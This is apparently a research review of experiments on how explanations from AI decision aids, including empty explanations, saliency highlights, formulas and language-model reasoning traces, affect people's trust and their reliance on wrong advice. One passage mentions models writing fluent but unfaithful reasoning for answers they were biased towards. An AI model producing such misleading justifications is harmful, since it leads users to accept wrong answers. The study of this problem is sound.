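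*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that few researchers include a placebo group, which gets empty explanations, and the studies it reviews have conflicting results. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none. But Liu found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human, and Lee and colleagues found that empty explanations made human content moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. The last two findings suggest that people don't accept just any reason a machine gives them.

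### Do people notice that an explanation is empty?

Some uninformative explanations raise trust. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested explanations on Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises, with 37 students aged 13 to 18. After each of five exercises, the site suggested three more. Twelve students read that a suggested exercise matched their level and how many attempts they would probably need, and saw a chart of how many attempts their peers had needed. Another twelve read only that the site recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The other thirteen saw no explanation.

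The empty explanation did not significantly raise any of the trust ratings. The real explanation raised a combined trust score, but that score included a question about how transparent the site seemed. The real explanation made no significant difference to students' answers to a single direct question about trust.

However, students given empty explanations accepted more recommendations than students given none, so empty explanations may have changed what the students did without changing how much trust they reported. The evidence for this is weak, because the *p*-value was 0.039 on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and Ooge and colleagues made many comparisons. The students also had little reason to be careful, since accepting an unsuitable recommendation meant doing just one unsuitable maths exercise.

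Some students complained that the site's only explanation was that the algorithm had calculated its recommendation. Another was satisfied: "Wiski says that the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm". Two students who had seen no explanation seemed to think they had. Eiband and colleagues had suggested using empty explanations as placeholders until a system had enough information for real ones. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because the students who saw empty explanations gave the site the lowest typical ratings for integrity, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

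Shymanski and colleagues' own experiment was larger, with 189 people in three groups of 63. Participants chose the ages at which people should claim US Social Security benefits to receive the most money. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group then read an explanation with useful information, another read an empty one, and the third read no explanation. In ten further cases without help, people who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones. Those who had read empty explanations did not do detectably better than those who had read none. Still, people rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying.

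Being satisfied with an explanation is different from trusting a system. These participants saw the correct answer before they read the explanation, so they never had to decide whether to rely on the program's advice. With groups of 63, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference in satisfaction smaller than about half a standard deviation. But it shows that people can give similar ratings to an explanation that teaches them something and one that doesn't.

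In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a placebo control to test explanations written by language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 took the place of human readers and judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not make their judgements more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the models more confident, and attribute this to the presence of text rather than its content. But the effect was inconsistent. In one experiment, adding an explanation to the figures it described raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant. People may not react to text as these models did.

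### Explanations that look wrong

An explanation can also be meaningless because it points to the wrong things, and this can lower people's opinion of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 pictures that a simulated classifier had labelled "cat" or "dog". Some students saw red boxes marking the parts that had supposedly decided the label. The boxes covered either telling features, such as the eyes, ears and snout, or the background and nondescript patches of fur. Other students saw no boxes. The classifier was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest.

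Afterwards, the students looked at 50 new pictures and predicted whether the classifier would label each one correctly. Those who had seen boxes in odd places expected significantly more mistakes than the others, although the classifier had been just as accurate for them. Students who had seen boxes in sensible places did not expect fewer mistakes than those who had seen no boxes.

Nourani and colleagues describe the students' lower expectations as an underestimate of the system, which is right if only the classifier's record matters. But a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well fail on new pictures, so the students had some reason to be wary. A strange explanation doesn't always mean the system is bad, though. Nourani and colleagues point out that a model might really use such features, in which case an explanation that looks meaningless would be faithful. A developer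 who honestly shows how an accurate but unusual system works could lose more trust than one who writes "because the algorithm calculated it".

### Made-up reasons for Eurovision results

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. Eighty people each guessed whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI system, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Forty of them also saw explanations by ChatGPT, which Spillner and colleagues had told to justify each prediction with a randomly chosen line from the lyrics.

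Seven of the 40 people who saw these explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only the predictions. The difference was not significant, and the result is compatible with explanations lowering that share by up to 25 percentage points or raising it by up to 10. The experiment therefore can't rule out that bogus explanations make people somewhat more likely to follow an AI. Both groups accepted only about 8% of the AI's suggestions to change an answer, which left little room for explanations to reduce reliance further. By chance, people in the explanation group had also got more answers right before seeing any advice (70% against 63%), so they had less reason to switch.

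Reported trust, however, was slightly higher with explanations. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, although only 31 people completed that questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues had thought people might spot the trick, because some explanations mentioned information the AI was not supposed to have, such as the singer's delivery. Nobody pointed this out, and most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible.

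### When the content matters

These results may differ partly because the stakes did. Langer and colleagues' empty reason stopped working when the favour was large. Eiband and colleagues chose a nutrition app because it was low-risk, and suggested testing empty explanations where mistakes are serious, as in medicine. None of the software experiments described here compared high stakes with low ones, so the idea that people read explanations more critically when more is at stake rests mainly on the photocopier evidence, which is weak.

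The evidence that content matters is stronger when people can see something wrong with the explanation. They can object to a box around a patch of grass in a way they can't object to a sentence about "the algorithm". Nourani and colleagues also asked students to rate how well each explanation fitted its label, which made them look at every box. Someone using an app at home gets no such instruction and may skim or skip the explanation.

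Knowing the task should also help people judge whether an AI is right. Most people can check whether it has correctly told a cat from a dog, but few can check whether an app has correctly calculated someone's nutritional needs. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health information, cites studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject.

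But people can resist an explanation without seeing through it. Spillner and colleagues' participants didn't notice that some of the reasons were impossible, but kept nearly all their own answers. They had already listened to the songs and made up their minds. The researchers suspect that committing to an answer first made people more attached to it. If so, people who see the AI's answer straight away, as users of many real systems do, would not have that protection.

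## When a decision aid is wrong, do explanations make people follow it?

Explanations sometimes make people follow wrong advice. In several experiments, people who saw explanations followed a decision aid's wrong advice more closely than people who saw only the advice. In others, explanations made no detectable difference, and on one task they seem to have helped people reject mistakes. It is harder to say whether explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice as much as acceptance of right advice, because few researchers have compared the two increases.

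### A system no better than its users

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that many studies had found people decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice, but that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. When detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%, so people would have done better by agreeing with the AI more often. To find out whether explanations help people recognise an AI's mistakes, Bansal and colleagues needed a system that was only about as accurate as its users.

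Bansal and colleagues used three tasks. In two, people read 50 reviews, either of beers or of books, and decided whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered 20 practice questions for the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, each with four options. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people in pilot tests.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
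|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Improvement on people alone when the AI helped, without explanations | 9% | 2% | 20% |

The last row shows relative gains in the main experiment. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI, a relative gain of about 9%.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online, about 100 for each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. In the simplest version, the explanation highlighted the words in a review that had counted most towards the AI's label, or gave a short argument for the recommended answer to an LSAT question. One of the researchers wrote these arguments, condensing the correct ones from a preparation book and composing matching ones for the wrong options. When the AI gave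 wrong advice on an LSAT question, people who were shown explanations therefore read a competent argument for the wrong answer that had nothing to do with how the AI had chosen it.

Participants earned more for accurate answers and found out after each item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus if their accuracy was above 90%, so they could not earn it by simply copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

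On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance on any task compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% with highlighted words.

Bansal and colleagues then separated the items the AI got right from those it got wrong. Explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. They had seen the same pattern in a pilot study with 150 people. They concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

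The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people with explanations were 5% more accurate than people without them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could spot these mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less. One participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. On beer reviews, another participant started out working alone, got several wrong and then switched to following the AI every time. Both were responding to the AI's record, which they knew only because the experiment told them the right answers as they went along.

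### Did right and wrong advice gain equally?

Bansal and colleagues did not test whether explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, although "regardless of its correctness" can sound as if the increases were equal. Their results for beer reviews suggest otherwise. If acceptance of right and wrong advice had both risen by 10 percentage points, accuracy would have risen by 6.8 points, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. Judging from the reported averages and the spread of scores, the true change in accuracy was probably between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of half a point, which is hard to reconcile with an equal increase of more than about one point.

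So on beer reviews, the highlights either barely changed how often people accepted the AI's advice, or raised acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. The AI gave 42 right labels and 8 wrong ones, so for accuracy to stay the same, each percentage point gained in acceptance of right labels would have to come with more than five points gained in acceptance of wrong ones. In that case, the explanations would have made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

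The LSAT results are less clear, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may then choose another wrong one. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found no significant improvement in how well people chose which answers to follow, which is compatible with equal increases but doesn't establish them.

Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information and analysed a sample of the replies. Among those in the sample who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. One of these wrote that they had become cautious because the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times". Others used the highlights to read faster, and a reader who skims between highlighted phrases can easily miss the sentence that shows the AI's label is wrong.

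In one version, a researcher, rather than the computer, chose the highlighted phrases. On beer reviews, 53% of people found the researcher's explanations useful, compared with 38% for the computer's, but these explanations did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate either.

### Seeing the actual formula

The computer's highlights came from LIME, a method that explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar cases. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations made from a second model may misrepresent the original. Perhaps people would catch more mistakes if they could see how the system really worked.

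*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model that predicted the prices. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version of the model used only those two features and another used eight.

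Most of the apartments were ordinary. The last one, which the researchers had made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom without adjusting for the unusual layout, so its prediction was far too high. For people who could see the formula, the cause of the mistake was on the screen.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only its prediction. The second experiment found the same result with 750 new participants and apartment prices closer to those in the rest of the United States. On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-feature model with a visible formula no more closely than the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed either model exactly.

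People who saw all eight parts of the formula, the most information given in any condition, made less accurate estimates for ordinary apartments than people in the other conditions, and their estimates were further from the model's predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. Showing the full formula seems to have made people follow the model less when it was roughly right, while showing a formula of either length made them follow it more when it was badly wrong.

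The formula could still help people find mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used it to work out what kind of apartment the model would overprice. But the participants were trying to price an apartment, not find a weakness in the model. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted participants from the apartment's strange layout.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for all the apartments before they heard about the model. This time, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes or how much weight they gave its advice. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting mistakes, except when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual layout. The harm therefore depended on people overlooking the unusual layout.

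In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with a visible formula than in the eight-feature model without one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the two-feature model more closely on ordinary apartments. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

These results are more consistent with transparency raising acceptance of wrong advice than with it raising acceptance of right and wrong advice equally. But the researchers did not directly test whether the effect differed between ordinary and unusual apartments, and finding a significant effect for only one kind doesn't prove that it did.

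### Job applicants with scores that were too low

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) made that direct comparison in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each participant read the applicants' CVs and saw an algorithm's score, from 0 to 100%, for how well each applicant suited the job. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. The accurate scores came from a pilot study in which six graduate students in organisational psychology assessed the applicants.

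About half the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each score. It showed how much five things, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's grade and English counting heavily against them, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues intended this mismatch to help, because anyone who compared the chart with the CV should have realised the score was wrong.

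The researchers measured reliance as the distance between a participant's rating and the algorithm's score, with a shorter distance meaning more reliance. On average, ratings were 14.7 points from the accurate scores and 26.9 points from the inaccurate ones, which were low, so people evidently noticed that something was wrong with them. Explanations barely changed the distance from accurate scores, but they kept ratings closer to inaccurate ones. This effect was modest, about a third of the typical spread between people.

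However, the trust participants reported in the algorithm after each applicant was almost the same with and without explanations, whether the score was accurate or not. Explanations also made no noticeable difference to how competent participants thought the algorithm was. They did make participants feel they understood it better, raising the average from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

This result warrants caution because Hunsicker and colleagues changed their theory after registering the study. They had planned to test whether accurate scores increased trust by making the algorithm seem competent, and whether explanations altered that process. While writing the paper, they decided to focus instead on whether a score violated the participant's expectations, a change they acknowledge in a footnote. They then predicted that explanations would make wrong scores more surprising, but found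 no sign of this.

The finding that explanations kept people closer to wrong scores came from a separate, exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned, although their registration did mention that explanations might persuade people rather than inform them. The paper gives a *p*-value below 0.001 for the difference between accurate and inaccurate scores. But the test statistic printed beside it, 7.40, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.007, which is still significant but weaker evidence.

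Measuring reliance as a distance can also exaggerate an explanation's effect when the advice is wrong. Suppose someone thinks an applicant deserves 75, and an explanation makes her move a tenth of the way towards the algorithm's score. She moves 1.5 points if the algorithm gives the right score of 60, and 4.5 points if it gives a wrong score of 30. The explanation influences her equally in both cases, but its effect looks three times as large when the score is wrong. To separate influence from distance, Hunsicker and colleagues would have needed to collect each person's rating before showing them the score. Three of the four apartment experiments have the same problem. The other did collect estimates beforehand, and in that experiment seeing the formula made no difference.

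On this measure, reliance rose for wrong advice but hardly at all for right advice. It is less certain that explanations made people give more weight to wrong scores than to right ones. The mistakes were also all large and in the same direction, and only 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Experts might make better use of explanations, since they know what a good reason in their field looks like. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease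 (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, then six with predictions from an AI model, three from a standard version and three from a version that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, one biased version always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, while its predictions for the other two diagnoses were normal. Jabbour and colleagues randomly chose about half the clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

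These explanations should have revealed the bias. One of the researchers told Axios, in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), that when the model wrongly predicted heart failure in overweight patients, it highlighted body fat. Another biased version used signs of age to predict pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians still diagnosed with it, even though the model had highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density.

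| Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions did a lot of harm, and explanations had no clear effect on it. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less accurate to 7.2 points more. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that explanations make experts follow wrong advice more. It also counts against the hope that experts will recognise bad advice when they can see that it rests on irrelevant evidence.

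The interval also allows for a larger effect than it seems to. The Hospitalist defines accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments. Each patient required three assessments, and the bias affected only one. If explanations changed accuracy only on that assessment, the effect there would be three times as large, between a decrease of about 8 percentage points and an increase of about 22. Because the results are averaged over all three assessments, they also don't show how often clinicians accepted right and wrong predictions, so we can't tell whether the two rates changed equally.

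The students in Nourani and colleagues' study did become wary of a classifier that relied on the wrong parts of a picture, but their task included judging every explanation. The clinicians diagnosing patients in Jabbour and colleagues' study, like the people pricing apartments, could do their task without asking whether the model's reasons made sense.

### Later clinical experiments

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians diagnosed possible skin cancers alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and explanations. Their accuracy, with cancers and harmless moles weighted equally, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the advice. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further among the 116 clinicians in that comparison, but it did raise trust and confidence.

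Clinicians trusted the aid more without making better decisions, but their overall accuracy doesn't show whether the extra trust was undeserved. They may have accepted more right advice and more wrong advice, with the effects cancelling out. Or they may have made the same decisions as before and only felt better about them, in which case the extra trust neither helped nor harmed their patients.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI, but the last increase was not significant. These averages again don't show whether the explanations had the same effect when the AI was right as when it was wrong. The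 review rated only eight of its studies, or about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

Some clinical studies can't test what happens when an AI is wrong because they include only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one example. In that study, an explanation could have improved clinicians' accuracy even if it would have led them to accept wrong advice just as readily. The paper lists this as a limitation and recommends testing different kinds of AI error.

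### The results side by side

The clearest evidence that explanations increase overreliance comes from studies of people who were not experts or had only some experience with the task. The clinical experiments don't show the same increase. Clinicians may be harder to persuade, but the experiments could also have missed an increase because they mostly reported overall accuracy, which can stay the same while clinicians accept more wrong advice.

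In the experiments that measured the harm from wrong advice alone, that harm was often larger than any that explanations added. Clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 points when they saw the biased model's predictions without explanations. People who saw only a prediction for the oddly designed apartments still guessed higher than people who had no model.

The table shows the effects of adding an explanation to the system's advice. "Right advice" includes the model's predictions for ordinary apartments, which were reasonable estimates rather than exact prices.

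| Study | Task | Sample | Effect on right advice | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Judging beer and book reviews; answering LSAT questions | 1,626 recruited, about 100 per condition | People tended to accept more of it | People did worse on beer reviews and LSAT questions, but better on book reviews |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2 | Pricing apartments | 2,000 | No significant change with a short formula; followed less closely with a long one | Followed more closely when the apartment was very unusual |
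| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiment 3 | Pricing apartments after making their own estimates | 1,000 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiment 4 | Pricing apartments, with or without a warning | 800 | Not compared | Followed more closely without a warning; no significant change with one |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Rating job applicants | 218 | Almost no change | Followed more closely |
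| Jabbour and colleagues | Diagnosing respiratory failure | 457 clinicians | Acceptance unknown; accuracy 1.5 points higher with the standard model | Acceptance unknown; no significant change in accuracy with the biased model |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* | Diagnosing skin cancer | 116 clinicians | Unknown; no significant change in overall accuracy | Unknown |
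| Neurosurgeons in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Reading brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | Unknown; no significant change in overall accuracy | Unknown |

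## Does showing a language model's reasoning have the same effect?

Showing people a language model's reasoning usually makes them agree with the model a little more often. In a large experiment, most of the extra agreement seems to have been with wrong advice, but in a much smaller one, nearly all of it was with correct answers.

A language model's reasoning could mislead readers more than the explanations from older decision aids, such as bar charts, because a model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer. It could also mislead them less, because the text a model writes while it works on a problem may contain doubts, false starts and corrections that could help a reader see that the answer may be wrong.

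### What users see

Users may see a model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or a justification the model writes after the answer is settled. Full traces are often long and repetitive. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes its traces available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seem to be summaries, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that most users have no established way of inspecting a model's steps, because products such as ChatGPT often hide them. Justifications are common in ordinary chatbot replies. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) points out that many models give an answer, explain it and then repeat it.

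Any of these texts can be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that wrote detailed reasoning for wrong answers that researchers had biased them towards. But an unfaithful text could still help a reader notice a mistake, so experimenters have to test separately whether it does.

### An adviser that lacks a fact

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates. For each candidate, they made a decision on their own, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

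For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI saw the same two scores, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. This score counted for more than either of the others in the formula that decided who was a good hire. Chen and colleagues told participants that the AI did not have it. They designed the task so that people would be less accurate than the AI on the first 20 candidates and more accurate on the other 20.

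One group saw the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. Another group also read a paragraph of reasoning, and a third group read three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra score for people only | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

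All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had a score that the AI lacked, but the drop was smaller among people who saw reasoning. The extra score also improved those people's accuracy less. Both differences were statistically significant, whether the reasoning was brief or extensive.

Chen and colleagues measured reliance, though they describe the result as increased trust. They asked people about their trust in AI only before the task, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the model's reasoning changed anyone's attitude.

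The effect is modest, since an increase of four percentage points is one extra agreement in every 25 decisions. But people often agreed with the AI before they saw its recommendation, so the effect is larger among the decisions that advice could change. If someone initially disagreed about 30 candidates in 100, four extra agreements would mean giving way on another 13% of those 30. Even so, the extra score improved accuracy for people who read no reasoning, and those who read the extensive reasoning kept more than four-fifths of that improvement.

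The averages also allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra agreement was with wrong recommendations. Accuracy may have improved less partly because agreeing with the AI more often on the first 20 candidates probably raised accuracy there, leaving less room for improvement. But extensive reasoning raised agreement on those candidates by only 2.0 points, so it can't have raised accuracy by more than that unless it also helped people reject wrong advice. The gain in accuracy shrank by 3.2 points, which leaves a drop of at least 1.2 points in accuracy on the later candidates. For accuracy to fall that much while agreement rose by 4.4 points, at least 2.8 of the extra agreements in every 100 decisions must have been with wrong recommendations.

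This calculation uses averages that each contain some error, and Chen and colleagues did not test the result. It suggests that people accepted more wrong advice when they saw reasoning, and that acceptance rose more for wrong advice than for right advice. Participants had some protection against wrong advice because they knew what the AI was missing, had a better basis for judgement than it did and had already committed to an answer. In the apartment-pricing experiments, by contrast, showing people a model's formula did no detectable harm when they made their own estimates first.

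Participants, however, read a rewritten version of Gemini's reasoning trace, because the original was too long. Chen and colleagues had a model turn the trace into three reasons that supported the final decision, written as if someone were working the problem out in the moment. For the brief version, they told the model that the decision must not sound difficult. They had suggested that the self-checks and uncertainty in AI reasoning might help people judge when to trust it, but the rewriting probably removed most of both. We therefore learn more from the experiment about one-sided justifications that look like live reasoning than about the reasoning itself.

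### Problems that people can't solve

Palod and colleagues did show people raw traces. In their study, 125 high-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

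There were five groups of 25. One saw only the question and R1's answer. Each of the others also saw one type of explanation, which was either R1's full trace, a summary of it by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a justification arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the justifications and the two-sided arguments.

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. The acceptance rates they report don't fit that description well.

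| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Right and wrong accepted, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 61% and 53% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 76% and 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 65% and 52% |
| Supporting justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 75% and 58% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 68% and 47% |

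The last column is calculated from two other figures in the paper, the share of right answers that people accepted (recall) and the accuracy of their judgements. When half the answers are right, the share of wrong answers accepted is 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. For the full trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%. The recomputed rates differ from the reported ones by less than 1.5 percentage points.

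On either set of figures, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. The supporting justification raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4 or 5. People who saw the full trace were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw the two-sided arguments, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided arguments as the only explanations that improved this ability. But the two-sided arguments made people more sceptical overall, so they accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

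Palod and colleagues also report in their introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased "false trust" compared with no explanation. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is a poor measure of overreliance. Even by this measure, people who saw no explanation did worst. Of the answers they accepted, 47.3% were wrong, compared with 41.9% for people who saw the trace and 43.9% for people who saw the justification. The researchers suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer, which is a reason to think the explanations helped.

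The significance tests are inconclusive here because they compare each group only with the group that saw arguments on both sides. That group judged answers more accurately than people who saw no explanation and was less likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw a supporting justification. Its difference from the group that saw the trace was not significant on either measure.

None of these tests compares the trace with no explanation. A rough calculation from the reported rates gives a 95% interval for the trace's effect on acceptance of wrong answers from 14 points lower to 14 points higher. For discernment, the interval is from 4 points lower to 34 points higher. The calculation treats all the judgements as independent, but each person made eight, so the true intervals are probably wider. The experiment therefore doesn't show that traces help people tell right answers from wrong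 ones, and it doesn't rule out that traces increase acceptance of both equally.

Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied from person to person. Comparing the groups on only the shared problems would have removed differences in difficulty, but the published rates combine all eight.

### Traces that seem to make sense

A better reason to worry is that the explanations least connected to the AI's own work gave participants the strongest feeling of understanding it. After judging each answer, participants reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said it had for 83% of the supporting justifications but only 56.5% of the full traces. Yet the model that wrote the justifications had seen only the question and R1's answer, not how R1 had reached it.

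People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and only 36% when they didn't. Working back from the percentages gives an error rate of 45% for answers with helpful traces and 56% for answers with unhelpful ones. A helpful trace was therefore a slight sign that the answer was right, but people seem to have treated it as a strong one. They accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, compared with about 53% and 22% when they didn't.

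Trust here seems to depend on a feeling of clarity rather than on correctness. But people rated the trace after they had judged the answer, and someone who has just accepted an answer may be more inclined to call its reasoning helpful. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people accepted the answer because the reasoning seemed helpful, or the reverse.

The effect of traces also seems to have depended on what people already knew. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, their judgements were right 59% of the time with a trace and 47% without an explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 64% of the time with a trace and 80% without an explanation. Reading a long, plausible derivation might lead someone to abandon a correct judgement. But each group had only 25 people, so differences in such small subsets could easily be due to chance.

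### Law-school questions again

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reused LSAT questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found a much more favourable result for explanations. Eighty people each answered ten questions with ChatGPT-5's help. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw only the AI's answer, a second also saw an explanation the AI had written, a third saw the human-written arguments from the earlier experiment, and a fourth saw the AI's probability for each option.

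| Shown with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Human-written argument | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. Someone who agreed with every answer would have scored 60%, so the explanations must have done more than make people agree more often.

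The table doesn't give the share of wrong answers that people accepted, but with ChatGPT-5's explanations it was at most 52.5%. Cohen and colleagues stress that even this group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

With 20 people in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper also seems to contain a reporting error. It gives the same test statistic, 22.30, for differences in accuracy and for differences in how often people corrected wrong answers, so one may be a copy of the other. Separate comparisons still support the gain in accuracy. Accuracy may have improved because ChatGPT-5's arguments for wrong answers had visible weaknesses, or because they discussed the other options in a way that pointed readers to the right one. People who can compare an argument with the passage it is about might notice either.

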